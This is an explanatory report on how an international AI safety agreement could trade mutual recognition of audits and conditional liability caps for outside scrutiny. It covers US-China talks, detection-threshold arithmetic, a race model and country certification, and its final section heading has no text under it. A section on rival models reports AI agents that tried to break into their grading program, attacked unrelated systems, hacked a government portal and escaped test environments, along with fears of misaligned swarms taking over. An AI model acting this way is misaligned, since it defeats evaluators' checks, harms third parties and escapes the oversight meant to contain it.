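# Mutual Recognition of AI Audits and Liability Caps for AI Developers in an International Agreement

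## The proposed bargain and its parts

Mutual recognition of AI audits and liability caps for AI developers are two incentives that governments could write into an international agreement on AI safety. With mutual recognition, an audit that a developer passes in one country counts in the others. A liability cap is a legal maximum on the damages a developer must pay when its model causes harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, accept outside examination in return for easier entry to foreign markets and smaller potential damages. Governments give up some control over what reaches their citizens, but learn more about models built in places where their own inspectors cannot go.

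### One model, four countries

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer has passed an AI audit at home and wants to sell its model in three other countries. An audit costs $5 million and takes two months.

Without an agreement, none of the three governments accepts the home audit. One cares most about what the model is capable of, another about who can get access to it, and another about whether a human can step in. Jurisdictions do differ in emphasis in these ways, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). So the developer pays for three more audits, which adds $15 million and, if the auditors work one after another, six months. It hands over much of the same information each time, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that companies will resist repeated requests for the same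 information and repeated evaluations that yield the same evidence. The delay also creates a safety problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model. By the time the last auditor signs, the model on sale may no longer be the one the home auditor examined.

Then a customer in one of the three countries uses the model to shut down a hospital group's computers, and the hospitals sue the developer. No law limits the claim. The developer files a claim with its insurer, which may cite a clause excluding AI losses. If the policy doesn't mention AI, which insurers call silent cover, the two sides argue over whether the insurer owes anything.

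Under the agreement, the four governments have settled on common audit criteria and on whose auditors to trust. An audit in the developer's home country counts in all four countries, and the three importing governments check only their own country-specific requirements. Each of the four has also passed a law that limits damages to $500 million per event for any developer with a valid audit. All four laws are needed because a cap in one country's statute does not bind another country's courts. The hospitals can still sue, but they can recover no more than $500 million in total per event. An insurer can still refuse to cover the developer, though it now knows the most it could have to pay for one event.

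### The terms

In an AI audit, an outside party examines a model or its developer against stated safety criteria. A laboratory does the same kind of work when it boils a new electric kettle dry a hundred times to see whether it catches fire.

AI audits vary greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" only for audits based on deep, secure access to non-public information, and they define four assurance levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They recommend the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two are not yet feasible. A government that recognised a foreign audit of this kind today would therefore be accepting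 a finding that depends in good part on what the developer says about itself.

A certificate is a written statement that a product, company or person has met specified criteria. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) formally defines it as a "third-party attestation", following the international standard ISO/IEC 17000. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, drawing on the same standard, adds that such a statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. If a certified kettle starts a fire, the owner can still sue the maker, so any limit on liability has to come from a legislature.

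Accreditation is an official finding that an auditor, such as a laboratory that tests kettles, is competent and independent. Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's audits or certificates, so a kettle tested in one country can be sold in another without being tested again.

Mutual recognition of tests on ordinary goods has existed for decades. When one signatory to the laboratory arrangement accredits a testing body, all the other signatories accept that body's results, which spares exporters duplicate tests (ANSI 2019). The two world networks of accreditors have since merged, and the new body will run a single arrangement, according to NATA's *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters*. China's national accreditor has been a signatory for laboratory testing since November 2000, according to the list kept by ILAC, one of the two old networks. ANAB, an American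 accreditor, is also a signatory, according to its *International Recognition*. So accreditors in the United States and China already accept results from laboratories accredited by the other.

The arrangement's signatories are accreditation bodies, and their signatures do not oblige a regulator to allow a product onto the market. The arrangement also does not cover AI safety yet. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) treats extending the accreditation networks to AI as work still to be done.

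Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. If a faulty switch in a kettle starts a fire, the maker may have to pay for the owner's ruined kitchen. Under a negligence rule, the owner has to show that the maker was careless, while under strict liability the maker pays however careful it was. American courts came to apply strict liability to many manufactured goods in the 1960s, as Ball (2025) recounts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

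A liability cap sets the most a company can owe for one event or period. For example, a treaty normally limits what an airline owes for a suitcase lost on an international flight, even if its contents were worth more. A conditional cap holds only while the company meets set conditions, such as keeping a valid audit. The $500 million limit in the illustration is a conditional cap.

A safe harbour protects a company that follows set rules from certain legal claims. Ball proposes one for AI developers that submit to yearly audits by licensed private bodies. It would cover only claims over customers' misuse of a model, and a developer that acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose the protection.

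People use "cap" and "safe harbour" loosely, but the two can work in opposite directions. Ball mentions an optional version of the safe harbour that would apply only to incidents below some size, for example $500 million of property damage. The table compares what a developer would owe under that version and under a $500 million cap, assuming it would otherwise pay in full and the safe harbour ends completely at the threshold.

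| Harm from one event | No protection | Cap of $500 million | Safe harbour below $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300 million | $300 million | $300 million | nothing |
| $3 billion | $3 billion | $500 million | $3 billion |

The cap protects the developer in a catastrophe but leaves it to pay for smaller accidents, while the safe harbour with a threshold does the reverse. Ball also allows a softer version, in which a developer above the threshold keeps a presumption that it took reasonable care, which the victim can try to rebut. Anyone judging a draft agreement that contains a dollar figure should first find out whether the figure is a cap or a threshold.

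An insurance exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy. Many household policies, for example, cover burst pipes but not floods. An AI exclusion removes AI-related losses, and some insurers already use one, as Brundage and colleagues note.

### Who gives and who gets

A serious audit requires developers to open up model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff, and it may produce findings they do not like. The market benefits they gain in return are fairly well understood. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* lists easier entry to foreign markets, fewer duplicate compliance costs and lower liability risk as reasons for firms to seek certification. The liability benefit is modest because the certificate only helps a company show that it followed recognised standards, and a court could still award any sum. A cap would be worth much more to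 the developer because it would limit that sum, but unlike the other benefits, it would come at other people's expense.

The bargain affects developer and buyer countries differently. A country with frontier developers opens its auditors to foreign scrutiny in exchange for easier exports for its companies. A country that only buys AI gives up its power to insist on its own tests and part of its citizens' claims against foreign firms, and it has no companies that benefit from the cap. In return, it mainly gets assurance about models that it could otherwise examine only from outside. That is probably not enough, and a buyer country would have good reason to ask for more.

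It could ask for help in collecting damages. Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that a judgment against a foreign developer may be hard to enforce if the developer holds few assets in the country where the injuries happened. He suggests treaties under which each country's courts enforce the other's liability judgments. Weil wants liability at the centre of AI governance and does not offer this as part of a deal on caps, but it would fit one. Victims could be better off with a $500 million award that the developer's home courts will enforce than with a $3 billion award that those courts ignore.

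Future victims give up the most in this bargain, and they have no seat at the negotiation. Their loss depends on how much the developer could have paid without the cap. Suppose the developer in the illustration has $2 billion in assets and no insurance, and causes $3 billion of harm. It is judgment-proof for the last $1 billion, meaning that a court can award the money but the company does not have it. Victims would collect at most $2 billion without the cap and $500 million with it, so the cap costs them up to $1.5 billion. That is less than the $2.5 billion difference between the two legal limits. If the developer had $100 billion, the cap would cost them the full $2.5 billion.

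### Where the parts come from

The elements of this bargain come from separate proposals, and each had a somewhat different purpose.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, contains the clearest use of market access as an incentive. It proposes an international organisation, modelled on the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping, to certify that each country's rules on civilian AI meet shared standards. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified ones, and might refuse to sell them specialised chips. The incentive is mainly the threat of losing this trade. The organisation would certify a country's whole regulatory system, and countries would not recognise each other's audits of individual developers.

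Scientists called for recognition in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came from a series of international dialogues on AI safety and urged governments to cooperate on safety assurance and independent audits. As worded in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, national frameworks may vary but states should work towards their "mutual recognition and commensurability". Commensurability is the harder part, because two frameworks have to measure comparable things before either government can sensibly accept the other's result. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) is closer to a treaty. It reviews earlier proposals and then suggests its own, under which developers above a set amount of computing power would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance, overseen by an international network of government AI safety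 institutes.

None of these proposals offers developers a limit on damages. That idea comes from Ball, whose plan is domestic and American. He doubts that a global regime has any path to success at present, but he argues that private governance bodies operate across borders more readily than governments do, and that the United States should build something at home that it could later export. His doubts do not show that a liability cap and an international agreement cannot work together, but these proposals do not jointly endorse the combination.

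Neither incentive is in force between the United States and China. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the talks the two governments opened in 2026 cover exchanges of practice on testing models before release. That is well short of accepting each other's results. An American audit does not replace the security assessments and filings that China can require before a company launches a generative AI service to the Chinese public, a system that The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains.

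The cap has a political problem in Washington. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary who leads the American side of the AI talks, told a House committee in September 2026 that the government should not give AI companies "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. The conditional cap is narrower than a blank check, since the developer in the illustration would still owe up to $500 million and would lose the cap if it lost its audit. But Bessent argued that developers take care because they are liable for what they build, and that argument applies to caps too. In Congress, the CLAIM Act would instead make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

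### What the bargain depends on

Three questions decide whether such an agreement would be worth signing.

Under mutual recognition, the importing government receives a finding from auditors whom the developer may have paid and whom a foreign state, possibly a rival, has accredited. To trust the finding, the government needs some way to check the auditors without redoing the audit, but the developer's secrets limit how closely it can look.

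A cap can weaken a developer's incentive to take care. In the illustration, once the damage from an accident passes $500 million, the developer saves nothing by limiting it further. The bargain relies on the audit to force precautions that the fear of a lawsuit no longer would. This is plausible for dangers that auditors know how to look for, but much less so for others. The incentive can also be weak without a cap. A company with $2 billion is judgment-proof beyond that amount, so it already has little financial reason to worry about the difference between a $3 billion disaster and a $30 billion one.

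A liability cap may not bring back insurers that have excluded AI from their policies, because it limits the payout on each claim but gives no information about how often claims will occur. Without insurance, a developer that lacked enough money of its own could not pay even the capped amount. Victims would then depend on a backstop, a promise by government or an industry pool to pay losses above what insurers cover.

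## What the United States, China and others need to verify

Before governments decide whose audits to accept, they have to decide what they want to learn from an audit. For most goods, such as kettles, a country can check what it imports and ignore the rest, because the product can only harm the household that uses it. An AI model can harm people in countries where nobody has bought it, so governments have reason to care about models that never reach their markets, including ones still inside a foreign laboratory.

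### Why a rival's models matter

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, describes the episode in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet. The episode involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a Chinese open-source model from the developer Z.ai helped to contain the attack. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked into an Australian government data portal.

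Australia and the United States are allies, but if American agents had entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have had to work out quickly whether it was under attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under attack. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has the same worry. When trust is low and time is short, a government may mistake a malfunction for an attack and retaliate.

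Governments also fear being the only one to slow down, because careful testing takes time and a country that insists on it may fall behind one that does not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree.

These worries call for different kinds of information. After an accident, a government needs a fast and believable explanation. To judge the risk of an accident, it needs to know how the other country's developers test and guard their models. To slow its own AI development, it needs continuing evidence that its rival has slowed down too, and this evidence is by far the hardest to get.

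### What the two governments have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open talks on AI. Xiao notes that the last official talks had taken place two years earlier. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York for 12 hours. Bessent said the two sides had formalised the dialogue and wanted an "incident line". According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, the next step would be shared protocols for the gravest threats, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

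Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has three sentences on AI. In them, the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", schedule the next exchange for November, and commit to a communication channel for AI incidents. The Associated Press saw no major breakthrough in the summit, in ABC News' report on the channel, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

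On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even if they do, an American official who learns how Chinese laboratories test for a dangerous capability still would not know whether a particular Chinese model has it.

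Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff (2026), Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This goes further than the two countries' November 2024 understanding not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The two leaders are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

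*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the text defines an incident, since the word could cover a stolen model, a hack or a market crash. The announcements do not commit either government to sharing test results with the other, admitting foreign auditors or accepting foreign certificates.

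### How likely detection has to be

Suppose the two governments signed a firmer agreement in which each promised that none of its developers would train a model beyond a set danger level without an audit. Either government could be tempted to let a favoured company skip the audit. Its decision would depend on what it would gain, how likely it was to be caught, and what it would lose if caught.

In a hypothetical example, a government that cheats gains g if nobody notices and loses s, through sanctions or the collapse of the agreement, if its rival finds out. A government that complies gains and loses nothing. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p) × g − p × s on average, so complying is the better choice when p is greater than g / (g + s). With invented values of g = 3 and s = 9, that threshold is 3/12, or 25%. Verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but the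 threshold changes considerably with the values assumed for g and s.

| Assumption | Chance of detection needed |
| --- | --- |
| g = 3, s = 9 | 25% |
| The penalty doubles to 18 | 14% |
| The rival punishes only half the cheating it detects | 40% |
| A compliant government runs a 10% risk of punishment by mistake | 33% |
| The gain from cheating rises to 27 | 75% |

The relevant chance is that the rival government learns of a violation, which depends on the auditor both spotting it and reporting it. If a home auditor has a 60% chance of spotting the violation and, if it does, a 40% chance of reporting it abroad, the overall chance is 24%, just short of what the first row requires. A government that recognises foreign audits has to ask about both chances. Repeated checks help, since three independent checks that each have a 10% chance of catching the violation have a combined chance of 27%.

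Researchers have included detection in models of the AI race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a player that skips safety precautions can be found out at every step of the race, which serves as a simple form of regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two careful players split each round's benefit equally. A careless player who works three times as fast as a careful one takes three quarters of the benefit if nobody notices, but the careful player takes all of it if somebody does. The temptation to skip precautions therefore grows with the speed a player gains by doing so. It would grow a lot if AI systems became good at building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

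### The Leuven race model

The calculation above looks at one government and takes the gain from cheating as given. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out what two rival states would do when each can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. Most of them are at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence.

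In their model a state that pauses and then wins does so safely. A state that races has a better chance of winning, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both states. Somebody wins even if both pause, so a pause is a delay for safety work. Four parameters describe the contest:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
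- The cost of losing control, C, is the damage from a catastrophe, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone is about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. When it is low, even a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

A state does best to join a pausing rival when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × R − 1,

where R is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even though its rival races.

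The paper sets W = 1 and σ = 0.1 to describe well-informed enemies in a winner-takes-all contest. If the two states are equally advanced, R is 50%, and a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If C is below about 1.6, both states race whatever the other does, which the paper calls Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to do what the other does, which the paper calls Trust. If C is above 8.9, both states pause whatever the other does, which the paper calls Safe Harmony.

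The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead of the other. Suppose C is 3 and one state leads by 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. But the laggard will pause only if C is at least 3.6, so it races. With the same C and no gap, the two states could have agreed to pause.

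No state in this model is ever caught cheating, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of verification could make a pause infeasible even when it is in both states' interest. The four outcomes still show where audits would help. Audits matter most in Trust, where each state wants to pause and only needs assurance that the other will too. In Preemption, a state would race even with perfect proof that its rival had stopped, so the agreement would need penalties or a smaller prize for winning. In Subversion, an honest audit would only show the leader that the laggard is racing.

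It is unclear which of these describes the United States and China. In a New Indian Express column, public policy professional Aditya Sinha points out that American leaders talk as if the winner's advantage were at its maximum. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump has said. In the setting above, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 would cut the cost at which two equal states can agree to pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes from 2023 onwards. Trump has since called fear of AI a hoax, so the trend is less clear among the people who would sign an agreement.

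The model is also crude. It has two players who choose once, treats each country as a single decision-maker, and ends as soon as one wins. Its most important omission for this purpose is the middle option that an audit agreement would offer, in which a state keeps developing AI but takes more care. Roussel and colleagues expect this option to be rational only under very specific circumstances.

### Who would gain from slowing down

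Amodei is the most prominent advocate of a slowdown that ends in an agreement with China. He wants frontier developers to first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

According to Sinha, this last step has four levels, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes. The lowest is a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons. The second is testing powerful models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The highest is a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify. The audits that this agreement would recognise belong mainly at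 the second level.

Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead. He supports restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and acting against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. He argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits. He restated this position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" and welcomed the incident hotline.

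Chinese critics see a plan to lock in America's lead in AI. The state newspaper Global Times wrote that the aim was to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Ministry of Commerce used similar language, "double standards" and "AI hegemonism", when Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies over alleged distillation, according to Xiao. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that when an American columnist reminded a counterpart in Beijing how long the Soviet Union and the United States took to coordinate on nuclear weapons, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union".

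The critics are right that Amodei wants to keep the lead, since he says so openly. The real dispute is whether a wide lead helps an agreement, and the Leuven formulas partly support each side. A wider gap makes it easier for the leader to hold back, as Amodei argues, but it also means the laggard must expect a worse catastrophe before it will stop, up to a limit. In the setting above, a state that puts the harm from a catastrophe at more than about 4.2 times the value of winning will join a pausing rival however far behind it is. Convincing Beijing that the danger is real would therefore do more for an agreement than further restricting its chips. Sinha complains that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with China.

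Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In effect, the United States would give up throttling in return for pacing. If it also threatened to throttle in response to violations, the penalty in the detection calculation would rise, and doubling the penalty lowers the required chance of detection from 25% to 14%. But China can also make threats. It restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs in 2025, and supplies to the United States fell. A penalty that hurts the country imposing it is less credible, and in the table above, a rival that punishes only half the time raises the required chance of detection to 40%.

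Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks that binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably not achievable for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two share warnings and approaches to testing. American officials could not simply rely on a Chinese assurance, but he expects that in conversation they could tell whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a danger. Such conversations would provide evidence of competence, but little evidence of whether a given company followed the rules. Sharing tests is also risky, because a method for detecting a dangerous capability can help someone build it. Sheehan would accept that tradeoff for a technique that made a rival's model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

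He also opposes trading safety for looser chip controls, because he thinks a half-hearted concession to another country will not make AI safe. A similar objection could be made to trading audits for market access. A government that wants the certificate mainly for its exporters has an incentive to make the audit easy to pass, so the more commercial its motive, the more the other side needs to check.

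Xiao's proposals are close to Sheehan's. She suggests emergency contact points in each government and a joint technical working group on evaluation methods, testing before release and incident reporting. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, wanted the September talks to cover how to moderate the speed of development, though it expected no treaty. Bessent sees less need for coordination. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes him as saying that the labs "can slow down anytime they want to".

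### What countries without a frontier developer want

The United States holds roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Most other governments will never negotiate as builders of frontier models, but many want a say in the standards that will shape their societies. The Korea Times suggests that they pool their resources. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that people exposed to the dangers should have helped write the rules. It proposes that a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition should have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them.

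Other countries' interests differ from those of the United States and China. The incident channel connects Washington and Beijing, so a country like Australia is not part of it. Chip controls aimed at China can also hurt third countries. Sinha, writing from India, says that every instrument for slowing China also slows everyone else.

They also have less to threaten with. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that the worst a small country can do to a cheating government is shut its developers out of a market worth 1. With g = 3, it would need a 75% chance of detection. If nine such countries acted together, the penalty would be 9 and the required chance would fall to 25%. A group of buyers would have good reason to negotiate jointly and to insist that any country may suspend recognition for all of them when it finds a violation.

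### What outsiders can see

In 1963 the Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests because, as Sinha explains, nobody could detect them from a distance. The later SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. Much of what governments want to know about AI is hard to detect from a distance, as underground tests were, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

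The table sets out the main claims that one government might make to another.

| Claim | What a foreign government can check for itself | What it can learn only from someone with inside access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer tested this model before release | How the released model behaves in its own tests | Which tests the developer ran, when, and on which version |
| The model has not crossed a danger threshold | Whether it can get the released model to show the dangerous capability | What the model can do without its safeguards, and what unreleased models can do |
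| The developer has secured the model's weights | Almost nothing, unless a theft becomes public | How the developer stores the weights and who can reach them |
| An attack by an AI agent was an accident | The attack on its own computers | What instructions the agent had and what it did before the attack |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Some Chinese developers publish their weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. American officials can download such a model and test it as thoroughly as they like, and the claim that the weights are secure no longer matters once they are public. If the weights stay private, outsiders can at most query the model through the developer's service, with the safeguards switched on.

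Outside tests can also show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not that it hasn't. If a government's experts get a model to give useful help with a weapon, they have shown that it can. If they fail, a more skilful team might still succeed. And the threshold may mean different things in different places. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set levels at which a model needs extra caution, but there is no common benchmark. One government therefore cannot yet accept another's finding that a model is below the threshold, even if it trusts the auditor completely.

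The biggest gap in verification is models that developers have not released. Salib and Goldstein note that the recent incidents involved powerful unreleased models that broke out of their test environments and reached the open internet. No foreign customer could have queried those models beforehand, and a rule limited to products on sale would not have covered them. An AI agreement modelled on the 1963 treaty, limited to what outsiders can see, would leave out the systems that caused the alarm, so governments would have to rely on auditors inside the companies to cover them.

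## Choosing what countries recognise

Auditors inside a company can see what foreign governments cannot, but their findings are useful abroad only if those governments accept them. A government might treat a foreign test report as one piece of evidence, or it might let a model onto its market with no further checks. Negotiators have to choose a point between the two. The more each country accepts, the fewer audits developers go through and the less control the importing country keeps.

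### From standard to market

A country can recognise another's work at any of the five steps that come before a product is sold abroad. For a kettle, someone first writes a standard, such as a rule that the kettle must switch itself off when it boils dry. An accreditor confirms that a laboratory is competent to test kettles, and the laboratory tests the kettle. A certifier, often the same laboratory, issues a certificate, and the importing country lets the kettle in. An audited AI model would go through the same steps.

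| Step | What the importing country accepts if it recognises this step | What it still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | The other country's safety criteria are as good as its own | Whether to step in if a model proves dangerous |
| Accreditation | The other country's accreditor picks competent auditors | The safety criteria |
| Audit | The auditor's test results are accurate | Whether those results are good enough |
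| Certificate | The auditor's verdict is right | Whether the model must also meet local requirements |
| Market access | Any model on sale there may go on sale here | Almost nothing |

Countries also recognise each other's rules without any agreement. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, point out that the United States imports Mexican goods made under less stringent labour laws, and that importing them amounts to accepting those laws. Similarly, a country that requires no AI audits already accepts every foreign model without an audit, so recognising foreign audits there gives developers no benefit. Recognition is therefore an incentive only in countries that require audits or credibly plan to, and an agreement has to commit its members to requiring them.

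What the certificate covers also matters. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* recommends one certificate for how a company manages AI, under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and another for the product. Someone buying an ordinary product, such as a kettle, needs only the product certificate, but a foreign government may care more about the company, since no product certificate covers a model that the developer never releases.

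### Test results, auditors or rules

A country that accepts only test results uses the foreign auditor's measurements but decides for itself whether the AI system is safe enough. This form of recognition gives up the least control. Two governments that disagree about how much danger is tolerable can still share measurements, so it is the most likely form to suit the United States and China.

But the measurements have to mean the same thing in both countries. A model's result on a safety test depends far more on the testers' time and skill than a kettle's does. The lack of standard evaluation methods makes results hard for others to verify or reproduce, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) cites Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, as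 saying that British government testers needed only minutes to get around the safeguards of new models in early 2025, but seven to ten hours for the latest ones. A country that tested one of these latest models for two hours would miss weaknesses that another country found in ten. An agreement to recognise test results therefore has to specify how much effort testers put in.

A country that accepts foreign auditors also accepts their findings, but the auditors apply that country's own criteria. For example, an American laboratory might certify that a product meets European rules, and the product could then enter the EU without further tests. Neither country has to agree that the other's rules are as good as its own. *Contribution of mutual recognition to IRC*, a study of international regulatory cooperation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found this form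 of recognition much more common than acceptance of foreign rules.

The importing country needs confidence in the auditors, and the existing accreditation networks supply only part of it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries on how they govern AI, includes an indicator for whether the national accreditor has signed an IAF or ILAC arrangement. A country can meet that indicator because its laboratories are good at testing household appliances, even if it has no competent AI auditors.

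Accepting another country's rules as equivalent saves developers the most work, because one audit against one set of criteria serves both markets. The OECD found two examples of this for goods, the EU's internal market and an arrangement under which most goods that can legally be sold in Australia can also be sold in New Zealand, and vice versa. The EU has a court and the European Commission to enforce its version. Australia and New Zealand have similar incomes, legal traditions and safety objectives, but still exclude some goods and laws. The United States and Canada had many of the same advantages but did not attempt this kind of recognition in their trade agreements.

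Some Chinese writers are more hopeful. In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026), Xiao Junyong, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, calls for a dialogue between the two countries on "mutual recognition of standards". He argues that their AI laws differ in form but have broadly the same objectives. Most of his examples concern areas such as personal data, algorithmic fairness and the protection of minors. Even if he is right about those, the two governments would still have to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release.

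### Certifying a whole country

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes assessing entire countries. It develops in detail the proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack to make market access depend on certified national rules. States would set up an International AI Organization, which would write minimum safety standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put the standards into law and whether its regulators could enforce them. A similar body, the Financial Action Task Force, already assesses countries' defences against money laundering by their rules and by 11 outcomes.

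The standards could require each country to license frontier models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A developer would send its regulator details of a model before creating it, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models. Because developers would need the licence before training, this approach can cover models that are never sold.

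Trade restrictions on uncertified countries would give them a reason to get certified. The restrictions would cover imports made with their AI and exports of models and chips to them. In a stronger version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified.

Trager and colleagues propose the stronger version because sanctions often fail when each country would rather leave the cost of punishing a violator to others. Under this version, a country that kept trading with a violator would risk losing its own certificate. Sanctions would be the default, and countries would have to cooperate to avoid imposing them. But this version would take more political will to launch, and if one large market left, others could abandon it too.

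The plan protects trade secrets better than international inspection would, because each developer deals with its own national regulator. Small states without enough experts could ask the international organisation to monitor their firms. The plan also has precedents. Ports can refuse or detain ships from countries that fall short of the International Maritime Organization's standards. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although Trager and colleagues note that its effect on money laundering is hard to assess.

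The plan is hardest to apply to the countries that matter most. If the organisation refused to certify the United States or China, every other member would have to stop importing that country's goods made with AI, which few could afford to do. The organisation would be under heavy pressure to certify both countries whatever it found, and the certificate would then carry little information.

The import ban would also be hard to apply. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, and customs officers cannot tell whose AI helped design an imported washing machine. Export controls on chips are more practical because few companies make the chips.

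Another option is a club of aligned countries. It could start sooner, and its members would share information more willingly, but countries outside it would have less reason to regard its standards as legitimate. The club could also coexist with a global regime by adding stricter rules for its members on top of a worldwide minimum.

### The EU-US agreement of 1998

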